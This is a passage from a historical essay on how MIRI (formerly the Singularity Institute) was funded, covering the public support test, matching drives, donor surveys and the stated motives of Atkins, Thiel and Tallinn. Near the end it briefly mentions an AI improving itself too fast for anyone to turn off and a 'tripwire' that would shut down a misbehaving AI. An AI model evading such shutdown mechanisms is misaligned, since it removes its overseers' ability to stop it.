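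Two versions of the test matter here. The one in section 509(a)(2) of the tax code suits charities that earn a lot from fees and tickets, because such income can count as public support. Section 170(b)(1)(A)(vi) is meant for charities that live mainly on gifts, and it leaves fees and tickets out. MIRI ticked the box for section 170(b)(1)(A)(vi) on its 2014 return. The form covers the five years from 2010 to 2014, so most of the data come from the period before 2014. The calculation goes as follows:

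1. Add up all gifts over the five years. MIRI had received $5,333,054.
2. Add investment income and small miscellaneous receipts to get total support. For MIRI this was $6,219,952. The $744,108 that it had earned from its activities, mostly the Summit, did not count.
3. Take 2 per cent of total support, which was $124,399. This is the most that any one donor's gifts can contribute to public support. Gifts from governments and from most other public charities are exempt from the cap.
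4. For each donor above the cap, work out the excess. MIRI's largest donors had given $1,860,446 more than the cap allowed.
5. Subtract the excess from all gifts, which leaves $3,472,608 of public support.
6. Divide public support by total support. The result was 55.83 per cent, and the charity needs a third.

MIRI passed the test easily, as it had with 58 per cent the year before. Its true percentage may be higher than the form shows. The form includes $1,000,268 of investment income for 2012, but ProPublica lists only $481, plus $332,324 from selling assets, which the test excludes. The figure on the form is probably an error that made total support too large and the percentage too small. Correcting it would raise MIRI's result to a little over 60 per cent.

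A charity with one very rich backer will find it much harder to pass the test. Suppose it receives $1,000,000 over five years, of which one donor gives $950,000 and a few hundred others give $50,000 between them. The cap limits the large donor's counted contribution to $20,000, so public support is $20,000 + $50,000 = $70,000, and the charity fails the test with 7 per cent of its total.

The rich donor cannot solve this by giving more. Each extra dollar adds a dollar to total support but only two cents to public support, so a larger gift makes the percentage worse. Only other people's money helps. If the small donors give *s* dollars, the charity passes when

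*s* + 0.02 × (950,000 + *s*) ≥ (950,000 + *s*) ÷ 3.

This gives *s* of about $433,500, so the charity has to raise roughly 46 cents from small donors for every dollar its backer gives. A charity with public support between 10 per cent and a third can still qualify under a more lenient rule if it shows that it is set up to attract money from the public. Even that rule would require about $82,600 from the small donors in this example, who gave $50,000.

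The cap also means that each rich donor can add at most 2 per cent to public support, however much they give. Had McCaleb, Thiel and Tallinn been MIRI's only supporters, its public support would have been at most 6 per cent. Seventeen donors giving equal amounts would be enough to pass without small donors, because 17 × 2 per cent is 34 per cent. MIRI did not have seventeen donors of that size, so it needed the many people who gave a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. This gave wealthy backers a practical reason to match small gifts, besides any encouragement the match gave other donors.

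### Whether the base broadened

In 2011 Reinhart concluded that the institute relied heavily on major donors. He thought this was improving, because staff had told him that 2010 brought more donations and more donors than any previous year. He expected the next return to show a broader donor base but continued dependence on the largest donors.

He was right in dollar terms. Everyone other than the three largest known givers provided at most about $309,000 in 2007, roughly $381,000 in 2010 and $695,000 in 2013–14. But the three largest still provided about half or more of income each time, and the big gifts grew about as fast as the small ones.

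We can use the Schedule A figures as a separate check, because the excess over the cap lets us estimate roughly how much the largest donors gave, though not who they were. If three donors exceeded the cap between 2010 and 2014, they gave $1,860,446 + 3 × $124,399 = $2,233,643, or 42 per cent of all gifts. If six did, the share was 49 per cent. Both shares are a bit below the estimates for single years, as expected, because different people make unusually large gifts in different years.

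The evidence that MIRI's donor base really broadened is strongest if McCaleb's gift is excluded as a one-off. Without it, MIRI raised $1,045,000 in 2013–14, and Thiel and Tallinn gave a third of that. Even if another donor had matched Tallinn, the top three would have given only 43 per cent, clearly less than in 2007. But excluding the year's largest gift tends to understate dependence on large gifts, and an organisation that relies on rich individuals will probably receive a few unexpected gifts like this in any decade.

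McCaleb's gift also accounts for most of MIRI's growth. MIRI reported that its funding rose by about 75 per cent over the previous year, which implies that it had raised around $900,000 in 2012–13. Without the XRP, the increase would have been about 16 per cent. Muehlhauser cautioned against reading much into the year-on-year comparison, because some supporters had previously bought Summit tickets instead of donating, and some who cared mainly about rationality training had moved their gifts to CFAR.

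By 2013, however, MIRI was much less vulnerable to losing a donor. Donors outside the top three gave $695,000 in total, and MIRI spent $702,093 in calendar 2013, so it could have lost all three and still nearly covered its costs. In 2010, losing Thiel alone would have left it about $665,000 to cover $644,669 of spending, with almost nothing to add to its reserves. Losing Evans and Tallinn as well would probably have forced it to make cuts. Much of the improvement came from MIRI's lower spending in 2013.

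The donors also came from a narrow social circle. Early in 2014 MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across it, and about 35 people answered. Twenty-one had found it through Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong, two blogs about reasoning, and four through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel he published free online. So about 70 per cent of the respondents had found MIRI through one employee's writing. The survey left out smaller donors, who may have been more varied, though MIRI's experience of looking for new donors suggests otherwise.

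Muehlhauser reported that it was still very difficult to win donors who had not already spent a long time with ideas about existential risk, advanced AI, rationality or effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources). MIRI therefore decided to keep looking for donors in the communities around those ideas, and would usually introduce outsiders to these communities before asking them for money.

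## Fundraising campaigns: small donors and matching challenges

The Singularity Institute turned to matching challenges after losing its first patrons. It usually held them in summer or around the new year, and most lasted a month or more.

In November 2002 Brian and Sabine Atkins announced that they could no longer give the institute money because of trouble with their personal finances. Their message survives in a reply by Yudkowsky (2002), in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*. They expected the change to affect only Yudkowsky's research, because other people's donations went into a separate main fund. The couple had therefore almost certainly been paying for his research grants, which would explain why the institute could report that no public funds went into the grants.

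The institute was still short of money for his salary in May 2004, when its new director announced a matching challenge to raise it. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, asked major donors to contribute a total of $10,000, which the public would then have 90 days to match. He had one pledge so far, $2,000 from Jason Joachim, who already gave $150 a month. The $20,000 would provide what Emerson called a "subsistence salary".

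The same bulletin lists all nine people who gave in March and April 2004. Five of them were monthly donors, who together gave $280 a month. If each monthly donor paid twice, the total was $9,160, of which Edwin Evans gave $7,000. Emerson asked every supporter to become a regular donor, even at $10, but at that level the institute would have needed hundreds of them to pay one modest salary.

The table lists the institute's drives from then until the winter of 2013–14. Many appeals went out before the drive ended, so they don't include its final result. Dashes mark terms and results missing from the appeals.

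| Drive | Dates | Backers | Cap or goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 fellowship challenge | 90 days, once backers had pledged | Joachim ($2,000), others sought | $10,000 | — |
| 2006 challenge | 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 | Thiel | $100,000 | Met |
| 2007 challenge | From May 2007 | Thiel and others | $400,000 | Probably fell short |
| 2009–10 challenge | December 2009 to 28 February 2010 | Evans, Rolf Nelson, Henrik Jonsson and others | $100,000 | Met |
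| Tallinn–Evans challenge | 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011 | Tallinn and Evans | $125,000 | Met |
| Summer 2011 | To 31 August 2011 | 19 named backers | $125,000 | — |
| Winter 2011 | December 2011 | No match mentioned | $100,000 | 20 per cent filled in late December |
| Summer 2012 | To 31 July 2012 | — | $150,000 | $70,000 partway through |
| Winter 2012 | To 20 January 2013 | Several major donors | $115,000 | — |
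| Summer 2013 | From July 2013 | — | — | — |
| Winter 2013 | To 15 January 2014 | Thiel | $250,000 | Met three weeks early |

### Thiel's first two matches

Thiel's first match was ten times the size of the 2004 challenge. Including his money, the drive raised $200,000, which exceeded the institute's total assets at the start. According to Timelines Wiki, he joined the institute's board of advisers on 13 February 2006, six days before the deadline.

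The institute then tried to raise four times as much. In May 2007 Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* reported a $400,000 challenge backed by Thiel. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) reproduces a statement, almost certainly Thiel's, pledging $200,000 and another $50,000 if donors matched half of the challenge within 45 days. The $200,000 was half the match, and other backers were to supply the rest.

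Reinhart found only $125,000 from Thiel for that year, $75,000 less than the basic pledge. The simplest explanation is that the drive fell short and Thiel matched only what came in. Followers of the institute later recalled different results. One thought the drive had not reached halfway by the deadline, and another put the total at around $270,000. The second figure fits Thiel's gift fairly well, because if he was matching half of what the public gave, his $125,000 implies public gifts of about $250,000. Full success would also be hard to reconcile with the accounts, because it would have brought in $800,000, more than the institute probably received in the whole year.

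Thiel may also have paid part of the pledge in 2008, or Reinhart's admittedly incomplete list may have missed a gift. But if the drive did fall short, it is the best evidence from these years that a backer actually withheld money when others failed to match it.

### Spreading the match among donors

The next drive depended less on one patron. MIRI (2009) lists Evans, Nelson and Jonsson among several sponsors. Nelson and Jonsson had each co-written a paper with the institute's researchers that year.

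Donors to this drive could give to the general fund or choose a research proposal, usually for an academic paper. According to a Less Wrong thread, *the last days of the singularity challenge* (2010), the general fund received $78,455 of the $100,000, so donors directed about a fifth of the money to particular projects. One donor cut back his personal budget for a few months to give $500 towards a paper on "hard takeoff", the idea that an AI might go from ordinary to overwhelming ability very quickly. Another considered paying for a paper on how many lives a dollar could save, but gave his $500 to the general fund because he thought the institute could better judge how to use it.

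The drive was $11,840 short when the institute's media director, Michael Anissimov, made a last appeal. Khan (2010), in *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*, relayed the appeal to readers of a science blog on the final day. On Less Wrong, 45 people responded with $4,500, an average of $100 each, which covered 38 per cent of the gap. Funding the whole drive would have taken a thousand gifts of that size, so most of the money probably came from larger gifts.

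A year later, donors gave the full $125,000 that Tallinn and Evans had offered to match. MIRI (2011) announced that the resulting $250,000 would pay for the coming year's operations. That sum was half the annual cost that staff quoted to GiveWell a few weeks later, and about a quarter of what the institute spent in 2011.

Thiel also offered a match that December, after an event where he introduced wealthy guests to eight unusual organisations. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* reported that he would match up to $1,000 per guest for each organisation until New Year's Day. If the reporter's guess of 200 attendees was right, the Singularity Institute could have received at most $200,000 from the match. The offer overlapped with the Tallinn–Evans challenge for eleven days, so a guest's gift to the institute in that time might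 have been matched twice, unless the institute had a rule against this.

The institute spread the match most widely in the summer of 2011, when nineteen named backers pledged a total of $125,000, or about $6,600 each on average. They included Evans, Zahra, Cartmell and Schwall, the PayPal co-founder Luke Nosek, a company called Quixey, and someone using the name Clippy. Pooling pledges makes a drive less dependent on any one backer. It also turns the organisation's regular large donors into backers, so the gifts to be matched have to come from everybody else. Zahra and Cartmell had given $198,000 in 2007, and the institute now had to raise $125,000 without counting anything they gave as backers.

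That winter Louie asked for $100,000 without mentioning a match. With a few days of the year left, the drive had raised a fifth of that. One reader thought the appeal was partly to blame. The first plan it listed was to hold the Summit, which he knew roughly paid for itself, so an extra donation would make no difference to it. He wrote a longer version making a full case for the institute and posted it for comment. Drives often fill late, so the missing match may not explain the slow progress. The summer 2012 drive had a match and was still less than half full when its organisers posted *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012).

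Both 2012 drives offered matching. Donors to the summer drive could earmark their gifts for CFAR, so its total would overstate what people gave for work on AI. The Singularity Institute (2012) first set a deadline of 5 January for the winter drive and later extended it to 20 January. The extension suggests that the backers were quite willing to keep paying, so the original deadline looks less like a real condition.

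### The offer of 2013

In the winter of 2013 Thiel was again the only backer, but on new terms. MIRI (2013) announced that he would match ordinary gifts dollar for dollar and gifts from "new large donors" with three dollars for every dollar given, up to a total of $250,000. A new large donor was someone who had previously given less than $5,000 in total and now gave or pledged at least $5,000.

At one to one, the public has to give $250,000 to reach this cap, and MIRI receives $500,000 in total. At three to one, the public has to give only $83,333 ($250,000 ÷ 3), and MIRI receives $333,333. At that rate, seventeen new donors giving $5,000 each would have exhausted the match alone.

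In practice both kinds of gift came in. If new large donors give *x* and everyone else gives *y*, the match is full when

3*x* + *y* = 250,000.

When the match runs out, the public has given *x* + *y* = 250,000 − 2*x* dollars, and Thiel's $250,000 brings the total to 500,000 − 2*x*. Each dollar from a new large donor uses up three dollars of the match that could have gone to ordinary gifts, so the more these donors give, the less MIRI has raised by that point.

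| New large donors give | Others give | Thiel gives | MIRI receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| $40,000 | $130,000 | $250,000 | $420,000 |
| $83,333 | $0 | $250,000 | $333,333 |

The higher ratio looks like a bad bargain for MIRI only if one assumes that the public would have filled the match at one to one. MIRI told donors that it did not expect to reach the cap without substantial use of the higher ratio. If the public gave $150,000 regardless of the terms, Thiel would add $150,000 at one to one, for a total of $300,000. If $50,000 of the public's money came from new large donors at three to one, he would add $150,000 for that portion and $100,000 for the rest, for a total of $400,000. The higher ratio therefore raises more when gifts are scarce and less when they are plentiful. In either case, MIRI gains donors who have given $5,000 once and may do so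 again.

The $5,000 threshold gave some donors a strong incentive to give more. If a new donor planning to give $4,000 added another $1,000, Thiel's match would rise from $4,000 to $15,000. MIRI also counted employers' matching gifts and pledges of six monthly payments towards the $5,000. A donor whose employer matched gifts in full could therefore qualify with $2,500, and MIRI would receive $20,000 in total, including $15,000 from Thiel.

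Muehlhauser told supporters that the drive had finished three weeks early. By then MIRI had received or been promised between $333,333 and $500,000, depending on how many new large donors took part. Ordinary gifts were evidently more plentiful than MIRI had feared, so the higher matching ratio may have cost it some money that winter.

### Whether the matches caused extra giving

A match can raise extra money if it leads either the public or the backer to give more. Both effects are hard to establish, and the institute never ran a drive with a control group.

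GiveWell argued in a December 2011 blog post that donors should not let matching offers affect their giving, because in most cases the backer would give the whole sum anyway. If that is right, a $100 gift usually brings the charity only $100 more, not the $200 that a matching offer implies.

A reader of the institute's summer 2011 appeal had raised the same objection. He asked what the backers would do with any matching funds left over, and whether they had signed a binding agreement to spend them on a giant party. If they hadn't, he saw no reason they wouldn't donate the money when the drive ended.

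One backer answered that his plan was close to that. He had set aside $1,100. If the drive reached 80 per cent of its goal, he would give 80 per cent of the $1,100 and spend the rest on a party he wouldn't otherwise have held. His employer, Microsoft, would match whatever he gave, so each dollar from the public would bring the institute three dollars. Another backer had set out the terms of his pledge in a digitally signed email. These replies are more convincing than a general assurance, but the first backer called his plan "totally non-binding", and his $1,100 was less than 1 per cent of the pool. The biggest backers did not describe their plans.

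Another reader tried to show why even a sincere backer might give more when matched. He assumed that each extra dollar to the institute is worth less to the backer than the one before, while a dollar spent on pleasure is always worth the same. He valued a donation of *x* at the cube root of *x*. If somebody else matches each dollar, that value rises to the cube root of 2*x*. The backer should give until the next dollar would be worth more spent on pleasure. On these assumptions, the backer should give 0.19 units of money without the match and 0.27 with it, or 41 per cent more.

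The result depends on the backer's pledge prompting the donor's gift, but the donor believes that her gift prompts the backer's. Each may give more because of the other, but they can't both claim full credit for the same two dollars.

Thiel's gifts are mixed evidence on whether matching affected how much he gave. In 2007 he apparently gave less than he had pledged. But he gave $250,000 in about 2010, when he was not backing any of the institute's own drives, and the same amount in 2013–14, when it was the full amount of his match. This suggests he had a set amount in mind for the institute. However, some of the 2010 money may have come through the match for his guests, and his gifts for the years in between are not known.

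Experiments by economists provide better evidence on how the public responds to matching offers. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Dean Karlan and John List, 2007) reports an experiment in which an American political charity wrote to about 50,000 previous donors. A third, chosen at random, received an ordinary letter, and the rest were offered a match of one, two or three dollars for each dollar they gave. The offer raised the share of people who gave by 22 per cent and the money given per letter, excluding the match, by 19 per cent. The higher ratios did no better than one to one.

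Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul (2011), in *Matched Fundraising*, found less reason to use a match. In their experiment, the Bavarian State Opera wrote to its customers on behalf of a music project for children. The average gift was about €74 with an ordinary letter, €132 when the letter mentioned that a donor had already given €60,000, and €92 when it offered to use that donor's money to match gifts one to one. Response rates differed little. The large gift probably encouraged people by suggesting that the project was good, and the opera raised the most by simply announcing it.

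Karlan and List's figure allows a rough estimate of what the Tallinn–Evans challenge might have achieved. If the match raised public giving by 19 per cent, people would have given about $105,000 of the $125,000 without it, so the match added about $20,000. That was the entire gain if Tallinn and Evans would have given their $125,000 anyway. If they would have given nothing, the gain was $145,000. It was probably closer to the lower figure, since Evans had been giving since at least 2004 and Tallinn went on to give far more. But the estimate is unreliable because the charities in the experiments wrote to tens of thousands of people, most of whom ignored them, while the institute was asking a small community that discussed its work every day.

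The experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of the $5,000 threshold in the 2013 offer. Karlan and List's donors got the same matching ratio whatever they gave, whereas MIRI's had to give $5,000 to get the better one. At least one donor said on Less Wrong that he had "borrowed" from what he expected to give MIRI in future so that he could donate $5,000 and qualify. MIRI gained Thiel's $15,000 sooner or more surely, but it may have received the donor's own $5,000 later anyway.

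Other donors described similar effects. The anonymous writer of MIRI's *Donor Story #1* had spent four months thinking about whether to give and was already convinced, but work and leisure kept getting in the way. The writer said the summer 2013 match "finally forced my hand". Without a match, this donor might have given later or never.

A match can also take money from a related cause. In February 2010, a donor who was undecided between the institute and research on ageing wrote that the matching offer had made the difference, and sent the institute another $900. The two causes had long competed for the same supporters. Fight Aging! observed in 2007 that the Singularity Institute shared major donors and volunteers with the Methuselah Foundation, a charity that funds research on ageing. In December 2013, matching helped decide where a regular MIRI donor gave, even if the donor gave the same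 amount as usual. Once MIRI's match was full, the donor gave that winter's money to CFAR, whose own drive had raised only about $8,000.

The drives therefore provide good evidence that matches changed when people gave and to whom, but much weaker evidence that they increased what people gave over several years. Timing still mattered to the institute. Before 2013 it had enough money to operate for only a short time, so it had good reason to want a gift in January that might otherwise have arrived in the autumn or not at all.

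### The appeals on Less Wrong

MIRI's appeals presented a donation as an unusually effective way to do good. It launched the 2009–10 drive by offering "unusually good philanthropic returns", meaning better odds of a good outcome from advanced AI and lower odds of human extinction. Some supporters tried to estimate how many lives each dollar would save.

If $500,000 of work lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, then with seven billion people alive it saves 70,000 lives on average, at about $7 each. Counting people who would otherwise never be born makes the cost per life far lower. But nobody had any way to measure the one in 100,000, and if the true figure is a thousand times smaller, each life costs about $7,000. The donor who was undecided about research on ageing had been persuaded partly by this sort of reasoning, after "shutting up and multiplying", a Less Wrong phrase for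 trusting arithmetic over gut feeling.

Appeals also treated giving as a test of sincerity. When MIRI thanked donors in 2011, it told them that "money is indeed the unit of caring", a phrase from one of Yudkowsky's essays. Yudkowsky's idea is that people show how much they care about something by what they will pay for it, and that most can help more by paying specialists than by doing the work themselves.

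Many donors announced their gifts publicly, often as a share of income. In *the last days of the singularity challenge*, one donor reported giving 22.5 per cent of his gross income that year, most of it during the match. Another, who earned Indian rupees, said that his $500 was about 3 per cent of his after-tax income and that the exchange rate "really pinches". The donor who had given $500 for the paper on hard takeoff said they hoped that posting about the gift would encourage others to give.

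In *SIAI*, Reinhart argued that giving and telling people about it was "far more valuable" than giving alone. He asked donors to explain their reasons on Less Wrong and to let the institute publish their names. He drew on an essay by Yudkowsky about why people who pride themselves on independent thinking find it hard to cooperate. They voice their objections but keep quiet when they agree, so each supporter thinks there are few others. Reinhart also wanted critics to write up their reasons, so his proposal was more than a publicity campaign.

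Announcing donations also puts pressure on people who can't afford much. During the summer 2011 drive, someone gave $5,100, which he described as the current balance of his bank account, and promised to find more. Another reader called this admirable but warned him that the greatest hardship was not necessarily the greatest contribution, and that he might do more good by keeping enough to rest and start a business. In 2013, a man in debt who planned to give CFAR $100 from his first pay in five years got similar advice. The community had urged people to give, and it advised these two to hold back only after they had announced their donations.

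The institute had to convince small donors that their money mattered next to Thiel's. Its best argument was the public support test, which gave people a reason to send even $10. One appeal warned that the institute was running short of public support at the time.

Some donors to the 2009–10 drive discussed whether to split their gifts among several charities. Yudkowsky and the economist Steven Landsburg argued that a small donor should give everything to the best charity, because a few hundred dollars won't change which charity is best. One person's friend objected that charities gain political influence from a long list of donors. On that view, it makes sense to give $10 to several charities and the rest to the best one.

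### Who answered the survey

Roughly 35 of MIRI's larger donors replied to its survey, and 25 of them had found MIRI through Yudkowsky's blog posts or his Harry Potter novel, which suggests that these appeals were aimed at the right people. Nearly all respondents said they gave partly because they thought MIRI's mission was highly important, and about half were also excited by its new focus on technical research.

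These numbers describe only the donors who replied and may not hold for the rest. MIRI did not publish how many donors it had asked. If it asked 50, and the 15 who didn't reply had all come by other routes, the share who came through Yudkowsky's writing would fall from 71 per cent to 50. That would still be a heavy dependence on one author, so the basic finding holds under fairly pessimistic assumptions. The four donors who came through the novel are too few to say much about fiction as a way of finding donors.

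The survey also left out readers of the posts who gave nothing, so it can't measure how well the posts turned readers into donors. MIRI advertised its drives on Less Wrong, which made its donors more likely to be Less Wrong readers. It might have found different donors if it had spent ten years asking for money elsewhere.

The answers about motives need more caution than those about first contact. People usually remember roughly how they came across an organisation and have little reason to misreport it. But donors asked by a charity why they gave will tend to mention what the charity is proud of, and in early 2014 MIRI was proudest of its technical research.

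## What the large donors said about their giving

A few of the largest donors explained their motives outside MIRI's survey. Brian Atkins argued with critics on a mailing list, Peter Thiel gave a magazine interview, and Jaan Tallinn spent about six weeks debating the institute's value with GiveWell. Thiel and Tallinn gave accounts again years later, and Thiel's later account is hard to reconcile with his earlier one.

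### Brian and Sabine Atkins

Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur in Atlanta, so the institute's first money presumably came from his business. He had met Yudkowsky on a mailing list for Extropians, who hoped that technology would free people from limits such as ageing and death. He wrote all the posts that explain what he and Sabine wanted.

In September 2000, when the institute was five weeks old, a member of the list asked whether it meant to do research on the coming Singularity or "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky replied that it would do neither: "We're here to build the superintelligence." In *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, Atkins (2000) added only that an enthusiast named John Smart was already working on the "other stuff", such as spreading the idea and eventually holding conferences. Six years later, the institute was running its own conference.

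Atkins worried about dangerous AI from the start, but mostly about AI built by other people. That October a critic on the list objected that the institute's own project was dangerous. Atkins (2000) answered in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat* that the project should be "the least of your worries", because the institute had no plans to use evolutionary programming. That method generates many variants of a program and keeps the ones that perform best, so the designers may not understand the result. Three weeks later, Atkins (2000) wrote in *Re: JOIN THE EXI! FUND THE REVOLUTION!* that AI researchers who never discussed these questions would do "clueless stuff" that was much more likely to end badly. He saw the danger as a reason to build the right kind of AI, and doesn't seem to have considered it a reason to stop.

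He also took part in the work he was paying for. In *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, Atkins (2001) asked people to read the institute's new text on Friendly AI and send comments. He suggested that "we" might offer prizes, perhaps a free lunch in Atlanta, for any comment that improved the text. By then the institute was doing less building than its founders' slogan implied. When it opened to donations that month, Yudkowsky listed its activities in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* as analysing self-improving AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity, and starting to "evangelize" Friendly AI to others in the field.

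These posts are good evidence of what Atkins believed, because he wrote them while he was giving and could not yet know how the project would turn out. But he was also defending his own organisation to people who might join or fund it. The couple stopped giving in 2002 because of financial trouble, so their withdrawal doesn't show that they had lost faith in the plan.

### Thiel in 2007

Thiel explained his reasons for giving most fully in an interview published in Reason as *'Technology Is at the Center'*. The interview took place in September 2007, between sessions of the second Singularity Summit. He did not mention Yudkowsky in it.

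Thiel called the institute "a group of really smart people working on an important problem" and said he gave to worthwhile projects that no market would pay for. If the institute succeeded, the benefits would be spread over all of humanity and might take 20, 30 or 40 years to arrive, and no company can wait that long or charge everyone who benefits. Thiel thought governments and universities wouldn't fund the work either, because it was too unconventional or did not fit their political agendas. He concluded that such causes were "systematically underfunded".

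He applied the same rule to research on ageing. In 2006 he pledged $3.5 million in matching money to the Methuselah Foundation, more than fifteen times his total known gifts to the Singularity Institute through 2007. AI was one of several neglected subjects that interested him, and not the main one at that time.

The interviewer asked about Bill Joy, a former chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, who had argued that people should give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology because they were too dangerous. Thiel agreed that the technologies had dangers but thought giving them up would make those dangers worse. He argued that if responsible people stopped, the Chinese military or terrorists might carry on, and only a totalitarian world government could prevent that. He therefore wanted free countries to "hit the accelerator really hard".

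He was much less sure that a Singularity would happen at all. He thought it could come from computers, enhanced humans or biotechnology, and that AI might be delayed by centuries if computer chips stopped improving. He refused to give a probability. He said that nobody in the early twentieth century could have put a number on the chance of a communist revolution either, but that people would have been wise to worry about one.

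Thiel's case for donating was fairly cautious. He hoped the work would help technological change turn out well, and he did not claim that the institute was close to building anything.

### Thiel's disillusionment

Fifteen years later he described the institute very differently, in his talk "The End of the Future" at Stanford's *Academic Freedom Conference* (2022) on 4 November 2022 and again at the Oxford Union the following January. The blog post *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes the relevant part of the Oxford talk.

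Thiel recalled that people around 2003 were still optimistic about AI, and that the institute "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology" that called for only a little care. By 2015, he had got back in touch with many of the people involved, and they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard. He said the group had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp", a reference to the desert festival, and had moved from transhumanism towards opposing technology. He told the Stanford audience much the same, but described his own involvement as peripheral. In both talks he said that a post Yudkowsky wrote in April 2022 had confirmed his suspicions. In it, Yudkowsky argued that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, of getting a powerful AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and should settle for dying with a little more dignity.

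Some of this is right. Thiel had good grounds for thinking that he was backing people who meant to build a Friendly AI, because at the time of his first match the institute's tax returns still gave that as its purpose, according to Timelines Wiki. The institute reworded its purpose in 2007, but in February 2011 its staff told GiveWell that they were still laying the groundwork for building a Friendly AI, a project that might one day cost several million dollars a year.

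The institute had already abandoned Flare, its programming language, by the time of Thiel's first match. Its recent record gave him little reason to expect that it would start writing an AI soon.

Thiel's memory of the institute as "accelerationist" is less reliable. Its founders did hope to bring about the Singularity themselves, but Atkins's posts show that they talked about the danger from the first year. Reason's reporter at the 2007 Summit wrote that the institute's chief goal was to make sure smarter-than-human machines would be friendly. Thiel was the one talking about accelerators at that event, and he may have come to remember his own enthusiasm as the institute's.

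Thiel's view of regulation hardly changed. In 2007 he thought only a totalitarian state could stop dangerous technology, and at Stanford he attacked Nick Bostrom, FHI's founder, for a paper that discussed global governance and preventive policing as ways to stabilise the world. In August 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that global control of computing power sounded worse than the dangers it was supposed to prevent. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024) reproduces the conversation, in which he also said he disliked effective altruists and "luddites" but thought "they are winning the arguments". The simplest explanation for the break is that people he had funded to make AI safe became more willing to slow it down, which he had always opposed.

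His disillusionment is harder to date. He was evidently still on good terms with these groups in 2013, when he spoke at the first Effective Altruism summit and, that winter, backed MIRI's matching drive. His last known dated gift came shortly before the year he says he noticed the change. This timing fits his account, but it would also fit if he had simply moved on to other things. If he did give up on the institute in 2015, he had waited about ten years for results, although he had chosen the cause partly because it might need twenty to forty.

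Thiel also used both talks to argue that technology had stagnated because people had become afraid of it, and the institute's history gave him an excellent example in a group of futurists who lost their nerve. He had long used his giving to make arguments too. Fortune's *Peter Thiel's contrarian strategy* (2014) reports that he "crafts his gifts to make a point", citing a foundation programme that donated to for-profit startups, including $350,000 to a company growing leather from animal cells. Thiel probably means what he says, but he also chooses which of his reasons to emphasise, so the 2007 interview is the better guide to why he gave.

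### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn came to the subject through Yudkowsky's posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. At the 2018 Effective Altruism Global conference in San Francisco, he recalled that an argument about recursive self-improvement had persuaded him. An AI able to improve its own design would become better at improving it, so its abilities might grow too quickly for anyone to turn it off. The mathematician I. J. Good had made the argument in 1965, but Tallinn found Yudkowsky's version very clear.

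Jaan Tallinn tested the argument for AI risk as he would have tested a program, looking for a "bug" in the reasoning of what he called "a bunch of weird people at the Singularity Institute". When he could not find one, he gave their conclusion some probability. Years of writing software had taught him what it means to specify a thought completely and how often confident programmers are wrong. Around 2010, with his work at Skype over, he told a Singularity Summit audience that he had probably finished the most successful project of his life and was working out what to do next.

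His statements at the time are consistent with this account. In the appeal for the Tallinn–Evans challenge of 2010–11, the institute quoted him as saying that humans would hand over control of history to machines this century and had only one chance to get it right. He also said that he had looked for an organisation on his side of the world that took the problem as seriously and had not found one, so he was willing to support one ten time zones away. The institute chose this quotation to raise money, and he had good reason to sound enthusiastic while asking others to match him, but it shows that he was already convinced by December 2010.

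Kahn instead attributes Tallinn's first worries to his experience as an early investor in the AI company DeepMind. That is probably wrong, because DeepMind only started in 2010 and Tallinn himself credits what he read on the blog.

In 2018 he said that for about ten years he had given a little money to capable people who wanted to reduce existential risk, then more if they stuck with it and became productive. He had supported between ten and twenty organisations and projects this way, including those at Oxford and Cambridge. In 2017 he decided to give on a larger scale. He explained, half-jokingly, that the economy might not survive the arrival of human-level AI, so there was no point in saving money that might become meaningless.

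Tallinn also lent the cause his reputation. Huw Price, the philosopher who co-founded CSER with him, had heard the arguments about existential risk many times, but began to take them seriously when he met Tallinn, who believed them and had a practical record in software. Donor lists don't include this kind of help, but it may have been worth as much to the institute as some of his donations.

### Tallinn's argument with GiveWell

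Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) is the most revealing statement by any early donor. It records a phone call on 10 May 2011 and the emails that followed until late June. Karnofsky doubted that the institute's work was useful, so Tallinn had to defend his giving against detailed objections, which donors rarely have to do in interviews.

Karnofsky first asked which of the institute's papers or tools would help make AI safe. Tallinn admitted that he did not know its research well. He thought its most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem. Asked whether it should now raise awareness or develop tools, he said tools were clearly more valuable. One example was a "tripwire", a hidden mechanism that would shut down an AI if it began to behave unexpectedly.

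Karnofsky compared designing such tools in 2011 to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn answered that he put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster "in double digits", which made him think like someone with a terminal illness. He said such a patient looks for a cure even if the timing is poor, because doing nothing is worse. Karnofsky also suggested that the institute prove its ability by producing something it could sell, such as translation software. Tallinn rejected this with the same comparison, arguing that nobody demands that a cure for one disease have another use.

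The comparison explains why Tallinn gave, but it assumes that the treatment might work. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, questioned this on the call. Tallinn had spoken of defusing a bomb, and Amodei replied that there might not be a bomb, or that it might look so different from what they imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off. Karnofsky added that people who know nothing about bombs may have nothing useful to tell the bomb squad.

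In the emails they argued about what kind of AI people would build. Karnofsky imagined a program that worked like Google Maps:

1. The user gives it a goal.
2. It predicts the results of each possible action.
3. It ranks the actions by how well their results fit the goal.
4. It reports the best one and does nothing else.

Karnofsky argued that research on Friendly AI would matter very little if the first powerful AI worked like Google Maps, which recommends a route but doesn't drive the car, because malicious users would ignore the research and well-meaning users would not need it. He thought it even more likely that limited AI tools would arrive earlier and do the institute's research far better than its staff could.

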